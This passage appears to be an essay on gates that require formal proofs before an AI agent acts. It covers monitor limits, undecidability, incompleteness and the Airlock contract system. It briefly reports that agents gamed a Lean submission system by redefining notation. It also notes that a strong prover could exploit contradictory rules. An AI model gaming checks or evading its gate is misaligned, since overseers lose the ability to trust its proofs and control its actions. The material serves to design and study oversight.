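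In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown replies to Lenman on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so people have good reason to follow them. This is reasonable, but records of how well a pattern works cover only observed effects. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

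### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The bednet arguments at least concern effects that someone can name. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants because they were not flammable or toxic like the existing ones. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases were destroying the ozone layer. A gate in 1930 could have required proof that the new gases would cause none of the known harms of refrigerants. That proof might have been valid, but it would not have covered damage to the ozone layer.

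A designer can make any list of outcomes complete by adding "something else". Suppose the listed outcomes bring a benefit of at least *b*, the unlisted ones have a total probability of at most *q*, and none of them does more than *L* units of harm. If *b* and *L* are positive, the expected value is then at least

(1 − q)b − qL

With *b* = 1 and *q* = 1%, this is positive only if *L* is below 99. But no one can measure the worst harm from an event no one has imagined, and past surprises are a poor guide to how likely such an event is.

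Moore raised the same difficulty about actions. He said that a duty is the best possible action, even if nobody could have thought of it. A proof that an action is best therefore needs a complete list of alternatives. A gate can avoid this by requiring only that the action be better than doing nothing, but the proof must still cover the outcomes of acting and of doing nothing.

### What a monitor can enforce

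Computer scientists face a related problem with programs that may run forever. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, divide requirements on a program's run into two basic types. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, and a *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. If *P* is the set of acceptable runs, they define them as follows:

- *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into *P*.
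- *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that puts the whole run in *P*.

"The agent never pays more than £500 without confirmation" is a safety property, because a single unconfirmed payment above £500 violates it and nothing later can undo the violation. "The agent eventually pays the rent" is a liveness property, because the agent could still pay later, however long it has waited. Alpern and Schneider prove that every requirement on individual runs combines a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, "The agent pays the rent, and pays nobody else first" is violated if the agent pays someone else first or never pays anyone.

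In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) considers a monitor that watches a program step by step and can only let it continue or stop it. The monitor has no access to future steps, so it has to stop the program if the run so far is unacceptable, even though later steps might have made the run acceptable. It also has to stop any unacceptable run after a finite number of steps. Such a monitor can therefore enforce only safety properties. It can prevent a shop from doing anything else between taking a customer's money and serving her, but it cannot guarantee that she is ever served, because the shop may do nothing.

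The result still applies to monitors for AI agents. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that checks rules such as "complete this check before releasing the file" over a whole run, and acknowledges that Schneider's limit applies. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows that a gate cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" if payments are irreversible. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, but if it blocks the payment, it may be blocking a run in which the confirmation would have come.

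A monitor is more powerful if it can hold actions back and insert others, like the one Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) describe in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. It could falsely report to the agent that a payment had gone through, wait for the agent to complete the rest of the transaction, and then release the payment and the other actions together. If all runs are finite, this kind of monitor can enforce any requirement that a program can check and that a run with no actions satisfies.

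The method works only when the monitor can delay actions that affect the outside world. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email, which the monitor cannot hold back if the next step depends on the reply. Similarly, Dunmore will not send a plumber if the monitor has only simulated paying the £120 fee.

The requirement that an action "does good in the end" is not a safety property, because a bad start may still lead to a good result. If an agent spends a household's savings on insulation, no bank statement can prove that the spending will never pay off. The requirement may also have a safety part, since some losses, such as a death, may be impossible to make up for.

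"Does good on average" is a property of a set of runs, not of any single run. An operation that saves 95 patients in 100 and kills the other five may be well worth offering, but no single patient's record shows whether the average is good enough. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call requirements on whole sets of runs *hyperproperties*. They give the example of a limit on a system's average response time over all its runs, where whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. "Does more good than doing nothing" also depends on more than one run, because it compares a run in which the system acts with one in which it does nothing, and a monitor can observe at most one of them.

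These limits apply to monitors, and a gate that receives a proof in advance can do better. The usual way to prove a liveness property is to find a quantity that cannot fall forever. If an agent has 12 invoices, and each step either pays one or returns it to the user, the number left must reach zero. The proof assumes that every step finishes, an assumption that may not hold if the bank's computer never responds. It also shows only that the agent will deal with the invoices, not that paying them does any good.

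### Whether a program will ever do harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no program can always determine whether another will harm people. The proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually halt.

Suppose someone had a perfect harm-checker. To find out whether a harmless program *T* halts, they could write a new program:

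1. Run *T*.
2. If *T* halts, do something harmful.

The new program causes harm exactly when *T* halts, so the harm-checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works for any bad state a program might reach.

But this does not rule out proofs about particular programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and CSER replies that engineers could build one that doesn't.

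That would be a significant restriction, since many AI agents already write and run new code. But a gate could require each new program to come with a proof, or could stop it after a minute and keep it away from anything it might damage.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) draw a similar lesson in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They want designers to build good behaviour into a system's architecture and require that the system always halts, instead of checking an arbitrary finished model. *Tether* (2026) has a language model try to prove in Lean that a particular set of rules for an agent is safe. The proof uses induction to show that the starting state is safe and that no permitted action leads from a safe state to an unsafe one. If the language model cannot find a proof, it looks for a sequence of actions that breaks the rules.

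Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that such results do not last. A fixed, finite system can in principle be checked, but no algorithm can always determine whether a system that rewrites itself will remain safe. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can keep its certificate. This is too strong if it covers limits imposed from outside. If every payment has to pass through a gate with a £500 limit, and the agent can't alter the gate, then no payment will exceed £500 however the agent rewrites itself, because the proof doesn't depend on how the agent works.

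Program-checking tools deal with undecidability by sometimes giving no verdict. *Proving Program Termination*, by Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, describes tools that try to prove that a program always finishes and return "unknown" if they can neither prove nor disprove it. An engineer who gets this answer can rewrite the program, test it further or run it anyway, but a strict gate treats "unknown" as a refusal.

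### Safe for ten days

The simplest way to avoid an infinite future is to set a *horizon*, a period beyond which the proof ignores consequences. Take an invented medicine that a patient receives in doses of 10 mg every morning. Her body does not clear it, and more than 100 mg is harmful. After *t* doses, the amount in her body is

x(t) = 10t

The proof is easy for a horizon of ten days, since 10*t* is at most 100 whenever *t* is at most 10. The eleventh dose takes her to 110 mg and harms her. The ten-day proof is correct, but it doesn't show that the harm comes just one day later.

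The gate could instead check each dose separately and refuse the eleventh. This works if she can safely stop at any time. But suppose stopping suddenly is also harmful, so she needs two more doses after the decision to stop. The decision then has to come by the eighth dose. A gate that checks only one day ahead will allow the ninth as an ordinary dose, because 90 mg is safe, and after that both continuing and stopping will harm her.

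Sometimes a proof needs no horizon. If her body clears a fifth of the medicine before each new dose, the amounts follow the rule

x(t + 1) = 0.8x(t) + 10

If she has at most 50 mg in her body after one dose, she has at most 0.8 × 50 + 10 = 50 mg after the next. She starts with none, so a short proof by induction shows that she never has more than 50 mg, however many doses she takes.

The proof holds only as long as her body keeps clearing a fifth of the medicine between doses. If her kidneys weaken when she has 50 mg in her body, and they clear only a twentieth between doses, the amount will pass 100 mg on the eighth dose after that. The induction covers any number of doses, but someone still has to decide how long to rely on a measurement of her kidneys.

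### Smaller worlds and discounted futures

A designer can also replace the world with a finite model. If the model has *N* states and a bad one is reachable, then some route reaches it without visiting any state twice, and that route takes at most *N* − 1 steps. Checking that many steps is therefore enough to determine whether the model can ever reach a bad state.

*N* soon becomes enormous. If each of 40 patients may keep, move or miss an appointment, there are 3^40 combinations, or about 12 billion billion. Dantas and colleagues report that methods that check every state of a model run into this problem on realistic tasks, and that most runtime monitors for agents guarantee safety only for the next step or a short period. A program can sometimes reduce the work by treating many states as one. But a 1930 model that left out the ozone layer would have given the wrong answer about refrigerants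 however many steps a program checked.

Another repair is to *discount* later effects, so that each year counts for a little less than the one before. Suppose a year's effects count for 95% as much as those of the previous year, and the difference between acting and not acting is never worth more than *M* in any one year. Everything from year *T* onwards then adds up to no more than

M × 0.95^T / (1 − 0.95)

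For *T* = 100 this is about 0.12*M*. If the proof shows that acting produces a discounted benefit of more than 0.12*M* over the first century, no later effects can outweigh it, and the gate has a proof of Moore's assumption.

But the new premises are hard to defend. Greaves's argument gives no reason to think that the real effects of an action shrink by 5% a year, or that they stay below any particular *M*. And if the discount reflects how much later lives matter, about 28,500 deaths two centuries from now would count the same as one death today. The overseers of a gate may choose such a rate for investments, where a pound next year is usually worth less than a pound now, but applying it to deaths is a moral judgment that many people would reject.

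### The special treatment of doing nothing

It seems easier to prove that an action is harmless than that it is beneficial if "harmless" means that certain listed events won't happen. This is a safety property, so the gate doesn't have to weigh gains against losses, and much of the success of formal methods comes from claims of this type. If "harmless" means that the action will never make anything worse, it is as hard to prove as benefit, because even helping an old lady across the road might eventually lead to a dictator taking power.

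Walking past her might also make something worse, so a gate that required proof that it never would could not allow that either. Designers avoid this problem by exempting inaction. In Ray's model, blocking a call has no effect on the outside world, so the gate can always block. Ray notes that the model leaves out delays and repeated attempts. Schneider points out that making a rule stricter never violates a safety property, and a rule that forbids everything satisfies them all.

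This exemption is usually sensible for a payment or a file deletion, because the user can often try again later but may be unable to undo a mistake. It makes less sense when waiting is dangerous, as when a burst pipe keeps flooding the kitchen while the gate searches for a proof about Dunmore.

Moore, Lenman and Greaves were writing about human choices, so none of this ignorance comes from using a formal language. No doctor or plumber can prove that a decision will turn out well over the next thousand years. People act on what they can foresee and correct their mistakes when they notice them. They can also be too confident, as the makers of refrigerants were, and a gate that required more evidence might have helped. But a gate that required proof of benefit over an unlimited future would also have blocked any safer alternative, because nobody could have proved that beneficial either.

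### The clinic's hope of fewer emergencies

The assistant's last reason for moving the appointment was that fewer emergencies would mean fewer lost slots for other patients. At the clinic's complication rate of 30%, preventing one case in five would spare six of every 100 patients like her. If each case displaces three booked patients, early visits for all 100 would save 18 slots.

But the early visits use 100 slots at short notice. If 20 of these would otherwise have gone to people who rang that morning with something urgent, the policy might do more harm than good. The clinic could find out by recording how many such callers it turns away and what happens to them. It could then give the gate a proof of expected benefit over, say, three months, assuming the coming months resemble the recorded ones.

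The reasons conflict more over longer periods. Patients who get early help might come to trust the clinic and report problems sooner, or they might ring about every small worry. The clinic's records will not show which will happen over the next ten years. The visit will also change who meets whom in the waiting room and what follows from that, but no one at the clinic has any reason to think these effects favour one date over the other.

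The designer could therefore drop the claim about benefit and choose a requirement with a deadline, such as "A clinician speaks to every high-risk patient within seven days." The deadline makes it a safety property, since the record will show any failure by the eighth day. But Schneider points out that a monitor can't enforce a deadline by stopping a program, because it can't stop time. Even if the gate blocks every proposal to move the appointment, the seven days can pass without a clinician speaking to the patient.

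A gate that can add actions would do better. If no clinician has spoken to the patient by the fifth day, the gate could add her to the duty nurse's call list. It could do this without proof that the call will do good in the long run, and the nurse would not look for such proof before calling her.

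## How far enlarging the rule base helps

The clinic's seven-day deadline was another addition to a rule base, like the confidence bounds, appointed experts and signed records before it. Each addition helps with one kind of reason. A gate's designer can also strengthen it in more general ways, by adding axioms, adopting a language in which no program can decide every claim, or letting people change the rules while the agent is working. These methods all make more proofs available, and most require somebody to trust something new.

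### Axioms for what the rules leave open

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent rule base with enough arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, which may look like the main obstacle to a gate that requires proof. His second theorem shows that no such rule base can prove its own consistency (Walsh, 2021, *On the hierarchy of natural theories*).

Neither theorem explains why the household's agent could not pay Dunmore. The only arithmetic in its rules is adding and comparing sums of money, and arithmetic with addition only is complete, so every true statement in it has a proof. But no theorem about numbers implies that a plumber is honest. Adding the premise that Dunmore is an approved payee closes that gap, whereas adding one of Gödel's unprovable sentences as an axiom gives a larger theory with a new unprovable sentence.

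The second theorem matters more when one gate relies on another. Suppose two gates use the same rules, which include full arithmetic, and the first reports that it has checked a proof of some claim φ. The second gate then knows that the rules yield a proof of φ. To conclude φ itself, it needs a *reflection principle*:

if the rules prove φ, then φ

Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a theory of this kind can prove the principle for a particular φ only if it can already prove φ. The designer therefore has to add the principle as an axiom. This requires little extra trust, because anyone who acts on what these rules prove already assumes it is true.

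### Shorter proofs

A new axiom can also shorten the proofs of claims that the old rules already covered. Daoud and Pakhomov (2026), in *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields*, credit Gödel with this discovery. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) includes a Lean proof of a later version by Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski. Take a theory T and a sentence σ such that no program can decide what follows from T together with the denial of σ. Then for any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, T proves some claim π for which

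f(shortest proof of π from T and σ) < shortest proof of π from T alone

If *f*(n) is 2ⁿ, for example, and the proof with the new axiom takes 100 symbols, the shortest proof without it takes more than 10³⁰.

To see why, take any claim φ and consider the statement "σ or φ". With σ as an axiom, this statement has a short proof. Without σ, proving it amounts to proving φ from T and the denial of σ. No computable *f* can limit how much longer the second proof could be, because a program could then decide what follows from T and the denial of σ by checking every proof up to that limit, and no program can decide this.

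The argument does not require σ to be true. A false axiom can shorten proofs just as much, and an axiom that contradicts the others gives every statement a short proof. Shorter proofs are therefore not evidence that a new axiom is safe.

A designer can sometimes have the shorter proofs without this risk. Daoud and Pakhomov compare two sets of axioms for arithmetic with addition only that prove the same claims. One set allows proof by induction on any formula. The other replaces induction with a separate axiom for each prime number *p*, stating that every number leaves a remainder between 0 and *p* − 1 when divided by *p*. Induction gives a short proof, for example, that every number can be divided, with a remainder, by every positive number up to 2^64. The proof works because 0 has this property, and adding 1 to a number either raises its remainder by 1 or returns it to 0. Without induction,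 any proof of this claim has to include an axiom more than 4 billion symbols long.

Switching from the second set to the first would make some proofs far shorter without allowing any new conclusions. Some claims would still have enormous proofs, because Fischer and Rabin's lower bound applies to both sets.

*Efficiently Simulating Higher-Order Arithmetic by a First-Order Theory Modulo* (2008) says that shorter proofs seem easier to find, by hand or by machine. But stronger theories do not always give shorter proofs. *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* reports that allowing more kinds of induction in a weak theory of arithmetic shortens some proofs enormously, but that adding some principles about sets of numbers after that makes little further difference.

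Enlarging the rule base can shorten proofs, an effect called speed-up. This helps a gate when a proof exists but is too long to write down, such as a proof that a chess move wins. A general principle might replace millions of lines of play, but someone would have to find it first.

### Extending the rules without end

If a theory cannot prove its own consistency, a designer can add its consistency as an axiom. The new theory cannot prove its own consistency either, so the designer can repeat the step, and after infinitely many steps can combine all the theories and start again. Alan Turing proved in 1939 that a series of this kind can prove any true claim of the form "all numbers have this property", such as Fermat's Last Theorem, provided a program can check the property for each number.

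Turing conjectured that adding reflection principles in the same way would reach every truth of arithmetic. Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that this was wrong, but that a stronger principle does succeed:

for every number n: if the rules prove φ(n), then φ(n)

Adding this principle repeatedly eventually makes it possible to prove any true statement of arithmetic. In *Feferman's completeness theorem*, Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) give new proofs of Feferman's result and work out how far the additions must go for statements of different complexity.

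The theorem depends on a trick in how the axioms are listed, so it isn't a way around Gödel. A theory with infinitely many axioms needs a program to list them, and different programs can produce the same list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* shows that the trick works even on the original theory. Suppose a program lists the usual axioms while searching for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, and adds "0 = 1" if it finds one. The theory can prove that if this list is consistent, there is no counterexample. Adding the axiom "this list is consistent" therefore gives a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

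But the list is the usual one only if the theorem is true, so a designer who accepted the new axiom because she trusted the usual list would be assuming what she wanted to prove. Turing recognized this, and Walsh quotes his remark, "This completeness theorem as usual is of no value".

Feferman's theorem has the same weakness. Recognizing the right series is at least as hard as recognizing that the statement is true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Pakhomov and colleagues point out that no single computable series can work for every statement, because such a series would amount to a theory that Gödel's theorem rules out. Complete paths through the possible extensions exist, but Walsh explains that identifying one is harder than identifying the truths of arithmetic.

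An agent that could extend its own rules in this way would also be dangerous, because some programs that look like the next step in such a series produce inconsistent theories. A gate that adopted one would accept a proof of anything.

### A question that a trusted system cannot answer

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, use Gödel's method to prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at once. They call a system *safe* if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know", and *trusted* if people assume that it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

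In the simplest case, a system *A* always gives an answer, and always the same one to the same question. Consider a program *G* that does the following:

1. Ask *A* whether *G* always finishes.
2. If *A* answers "yes", loop forever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

If *A* answered "yes", *G* would loop forever and the answer would be false. So if *A* is safe, it never answers "yes", and *G* finishes. Anyone who assumes that *A* is safe can follow this short proof, but *A* can never give the correct answer.

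The theorem is correct, but the person's advantage comes entirely from the premise that *A* is safe. If the designers let *A* use that premise too, *A* could follow the same proof and answer "yes", which would make *G* loop forever and the premise false. A second AI system could use the premise about *A* as well as any human, so the result does not reveal a special human ability. Panigrahy and Sharan agree that they have not shown human reasoning to be superior in general.

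Their definition of AGI is also very demanding, since a system that solved every problem except *G* would not qualify. Adding an axiom that settles *G* does not help, because they can build a new program around the improved system. They also prove a time-limited version. For any time limit, some program has a short proof that it will not finish in time, but a safe and trusted *A* would need almost the whole limit to establish this.

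A similar program could run the clinic's gate on itself to test whether it is harmless, delete the patients' records if the gate approves it, and print "hello" otherwise. A sound gate will never approve the program, so the program is harmless but has no proof that the gate can accept. This is a real gap, but the program it excludes has no practical use. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a safe and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

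The self-reference matters more if an agent wants to replace its gate with a faster one that uses the same rules. A proof that the new gate accepts only true claims would also prove that the rules are consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, the agent can't prove this from the rules themselves if they include enough arithmetic, so it would need approval from somebody who trusts the rules for other reasons.

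### A separate proof for each call

A rule can be safe and still block good actions because it is simpler than the requirement it enforces. The family's travel contract limits total spending, including fees, to €2,000 for three nights. A designer could enforce this by forbidding any night that costs more than €600. The family would spend at most €1,800, but the rule would block a stay with one night at €900 and two at €500, even though its €1,900 total is within the limit.

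Ciliberto and colleagues avoid such rules. Their gate, the Airlock, stores the contract's clauses along with a model of each tool, which describes every state that using the tool might lead to. From these it works out what the agent has to prove before each call. Let C(s) mean that state *s* satisfies the clauses, and let D(s, s′) mean that a call starting in *s* may pass through *s′*. For every state *s* that satisfies the clauses and fits what the agent can see, the agent must prove:

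(D(s, s′) for some s′) ∧ (for every s′: D(s, s′) ⇒ C(s′))

The first part requires the model to cover the call, and the second requires that the call never break a clause, even briefly. Without the first part, a call outside the model would pass automatically, because there would be no states *s′* to check.

Suppose the agent wants to book Hotel Aurora for the first night, for at most €900 including fees. The records show no spending so far and a rating of 8 for the hotel. The agent has to prove three things:

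- Total spending will be at most 0 + 900 = €900, which is within the limit of €2,000.
- Aurora's rating of 8 meets the minimum of 7, and there are no other bookings to check.
- The booking will not send the family's passport to anyone.

These must hold whether the booking succeeds, fails or is still waiting for a reply. Circumstances may also change while the agent prepares its proof, so the proof has to cover a stated number of the Airlock's regular control steps, each of which waits, corrects a problem or ends the contract. If more steps than that pass before the Airlock accepts the proof, the call does not run.

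The Airlock writes the claim itself because an agent that wrote its own claim could cheat. Lean lets users define new notation, so an agent could redefine the symbols so that a difficult claim just meant "true". According to Ciliberto and colleagues, agents have already exploited a Lean submission system this way.

The Airlock only checks proofs, so a contract can use a language in which no program can decide every claim. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that their requirement is the most permissive safe requirement, given the tool models and what the agent can see. If no program can decide these claims, any safe gate that makes its own decisions must refuse some calls that have a valid justification.

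But the hotel booking does not need an undecidable language. Once somebody had written the rule, an ordinary gate could add €900 to the amount already spent and compare the total with €2,000. The example is a good argument for deriving requirements from the contract, but it is weak evidence that agents often need undecidable languages.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract to its end, even if the agent is hostile. They have also formalized the system in Lean. The guarantee assumes that:

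- the proof checker accepts only valid proofs;
- the tool models cover everything the tools can actually do;
- the contract starts in a state that satisfies its clauses, and the control steps never break them;
- the Airlock runs as designed;
- the agent cannot act except through the Airlock.

The conclusion that the family is protected also depends on the assumptions that the records continue to describe the world correctly and that the clauses provide the protection the family wants. None of these assumptions requires the agent to be honest, which is a considerable achievement, but some depend on other people's systems. If a hotel can charge a cleaning fee that the model leaves out, the family may spend more than €2,000 even if every proof is valid.

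The clauses can also omit something important. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates and destinations to match. They suggest that, before signing, the parties record who is responsible for each assumption, what evidence supports it and which risks they accept.

In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes making proofs easier to check by turning a policy into a calculation whose result is zero exactly when the policy is satisfied. The condition *a* = *b* becomes (*a* − *b*)². "And" becomes addition, because a sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, and "or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if any factor is zero. A short cryptographic certificate can then show that the result is zero without the recipient repeating the calculation or seeing private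 data. Gabbay notes that such a certificate does not prove that the policy is the right one.

Nobody yet knows how much useful work an agent could do behind the Airlock. Ciliberto and colleagues have not measured how often agents find proofs in time, what resources this takes or whether contracts capture what people intend. They say future tests should count completed tasks as well as violations, so that a gate that rejects everything does not count as a success.

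Finding proofs is becoming a smaller part of the problem. An AI model that can formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days should easily prove that a hotel booking fits a budget. Some proofs will still take too long, especially when prices are changing, and no method can find a proof for every provable claim within a fixed time. But even a perfect prover could not deduce that the patient's friend is free to drive her tomorrow. As provers improve, missing premises and requirements that nobody can formalize will cause a larger share of refusals.

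Better provers also make mistakes in the rule base more dangerous. If two obscure rules contradict each other, a weak prover might never find the contradiction, but a strong one searching for a way to make a payment may well find it and use it.

### Changing the rules during use

After the burst pipe, the household might add two rules to the bill-paying agent's rule base:

- R5. If an approved payee recommends a firm, that firm is approved.
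- R6. If an approved firm asks for a call-out fee of £150 or less during an emergency, its request counts as an invoice that is due.

The agent can now prove that it may pay Dunmore's £120 fee. Harlow is approved under R1, so Dunmore is approved under R5, its fee is due under R6, and R3 allows the payment.

But R5 also applies to Dunmore, so Dunmore can recommend another firm, which can recommend a third, until the agent is paying a firm that nobody in the household has heard of. R6 does not limit the number of fees, so a dishonest firm could send 20 requests during one emergency and collect £3,000. The agent would have a valid proof for every payment. The household could prevent both problems by accepting recommendations only from payees the user has named and allowing only one fee per emergency.

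Someone other than the agent has to approve such changes, because an agent that could approve its own rules could add "The agent may pay anyone." The user would be the natural choice but is on a long flight, so the household might appoint a neighbour. A language model could draft the rule, although machine-written rules have often been defective.

A new rule doesn't need anyone's approval if it is proved from the existing ones, since it only shortens later proofs. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest building a library of such results, for instance on the maximum a payment tool can charge. The gate could also let the agent add restrictions without approval, since making a rule stricter cannot violate a safety property. But a new restriction could do harm by stopping a task halfway, as with the medicine that the patient could not safely stop taking.

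Before approving R5 and R6, the neighbour could have a program list every payment these rules would have allowed over the past year. The list might reveal the problem with R6 if several firms had asked for fees, but it would not reveal the problem with R5 if no recommended firm had ever recommended another.

A new rule can also conflict with an old one. Suppose the bank already required the user to confirm the first payment to any payee. R3 permits the payment to Dunmore, but the bank's rule forbids it. In a gate like the one Sankar and colleagues built, the prohibition overrides the permission, so the kitchen continues to flood.

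Designers could give priority to the newer rule, which would allow the payment, or to whoever has more authority, which would require ranking the user and the bank. The rules about payments do not determine which policy is right, so somebody has to choose one and add it.

Even an addition that contradicts nothing may later become false. Ciliberto and colleagues consider adding a list of completed purchases to a booking system. An entry that means the hotel once confirmed a booking remains true after a cancellation, but one that means the hotel is still holding a room becomes false, even though nobody has changed the list. The old booking tool may therefore need a new proof even if its code is the same.

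### Where justification stops

However many rules a designer adds, the gate has to use some of them without proof. Lewis Carroll illustrated this in 1895 with a conversation between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts two statements:

- A. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B. The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

Achilles wants the tortoise to accept the conclusion Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. The tortoise asks why it should, so Achilles asks it to accept a further statement C, that if the premises A and B are true then Z must be true. The tortoise accepts C but still not Z, so Achilles has to add D, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true. He can go on adding statements forever, because the tortoise accepts each one and never draws the conclusion.

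A verifier avoids this regress, as it does Ryle's, because its programmers built it to apply the rules. But the programmers can make mistakes. They could prove that its program is correct, but they would then need another verifier to check that proof. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest requiring several independent checkers to accept the same proof. If the gate combines their results correctly, only one of them has to be sound. This makes an error less likely, but people still have to trust that at least one checker is sound.

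Premises raise the same problem. The proof that the agent may pay Harlow starts from the premise that Harlow sent invoice 88. A digital signature could support that premise, but like the fridge sensor's calibration certificate, it would need further support, perhaps from a company that certifies who owns each key. Any finite, non-circular proof has to start from something it does not establish.

Adding rules changes the premises a proof starts from, which can still be very useful. The household may have much better evidence that the certifying company is careful than that an unsigned invoice is genuine. An unproven premise can have plenty of evidence for it, and people rely on such premises whenever they reason. The gate's designers have to decide which ones are good enough for the actions they want to allow.

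### What remains after the best repair

Four limits can prevent a proof from covering everything that makes an action good. The limit is *language* when nobody can write the requirement as a formula. It is *proof length* when a proof exists but is too long to find or check. It is *information* when the gate lacks a fact that somebody could discover. The fourth limit applies to *any reasoner*, and it arises when no person or machine could prove a premise, however much time they had.

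| Ground for the action | Best general repair | Premise left over | Type of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical evidence | Rules for probabilities and confidence bounds | The next case resembles the recorded ones | Any reasoner |
| Learned judgement | Predicates for cues that people can name, and a track record for the rest | The judgement is as reliable in this case as it was in the tests | Language; cost of proof in games such as chess |
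| Requirements that no formula defines | An appointed expert | What the expert approves really meets the requirement | Language |
| Facts that no axiom states | Signed records, sensor readings and defaults | The sources are right, and nothing unreported interferes | Information |
| Consequences with no fixed end | A fixed horizon or a deadline | Later effects do not reverse the result | Any reasoner |
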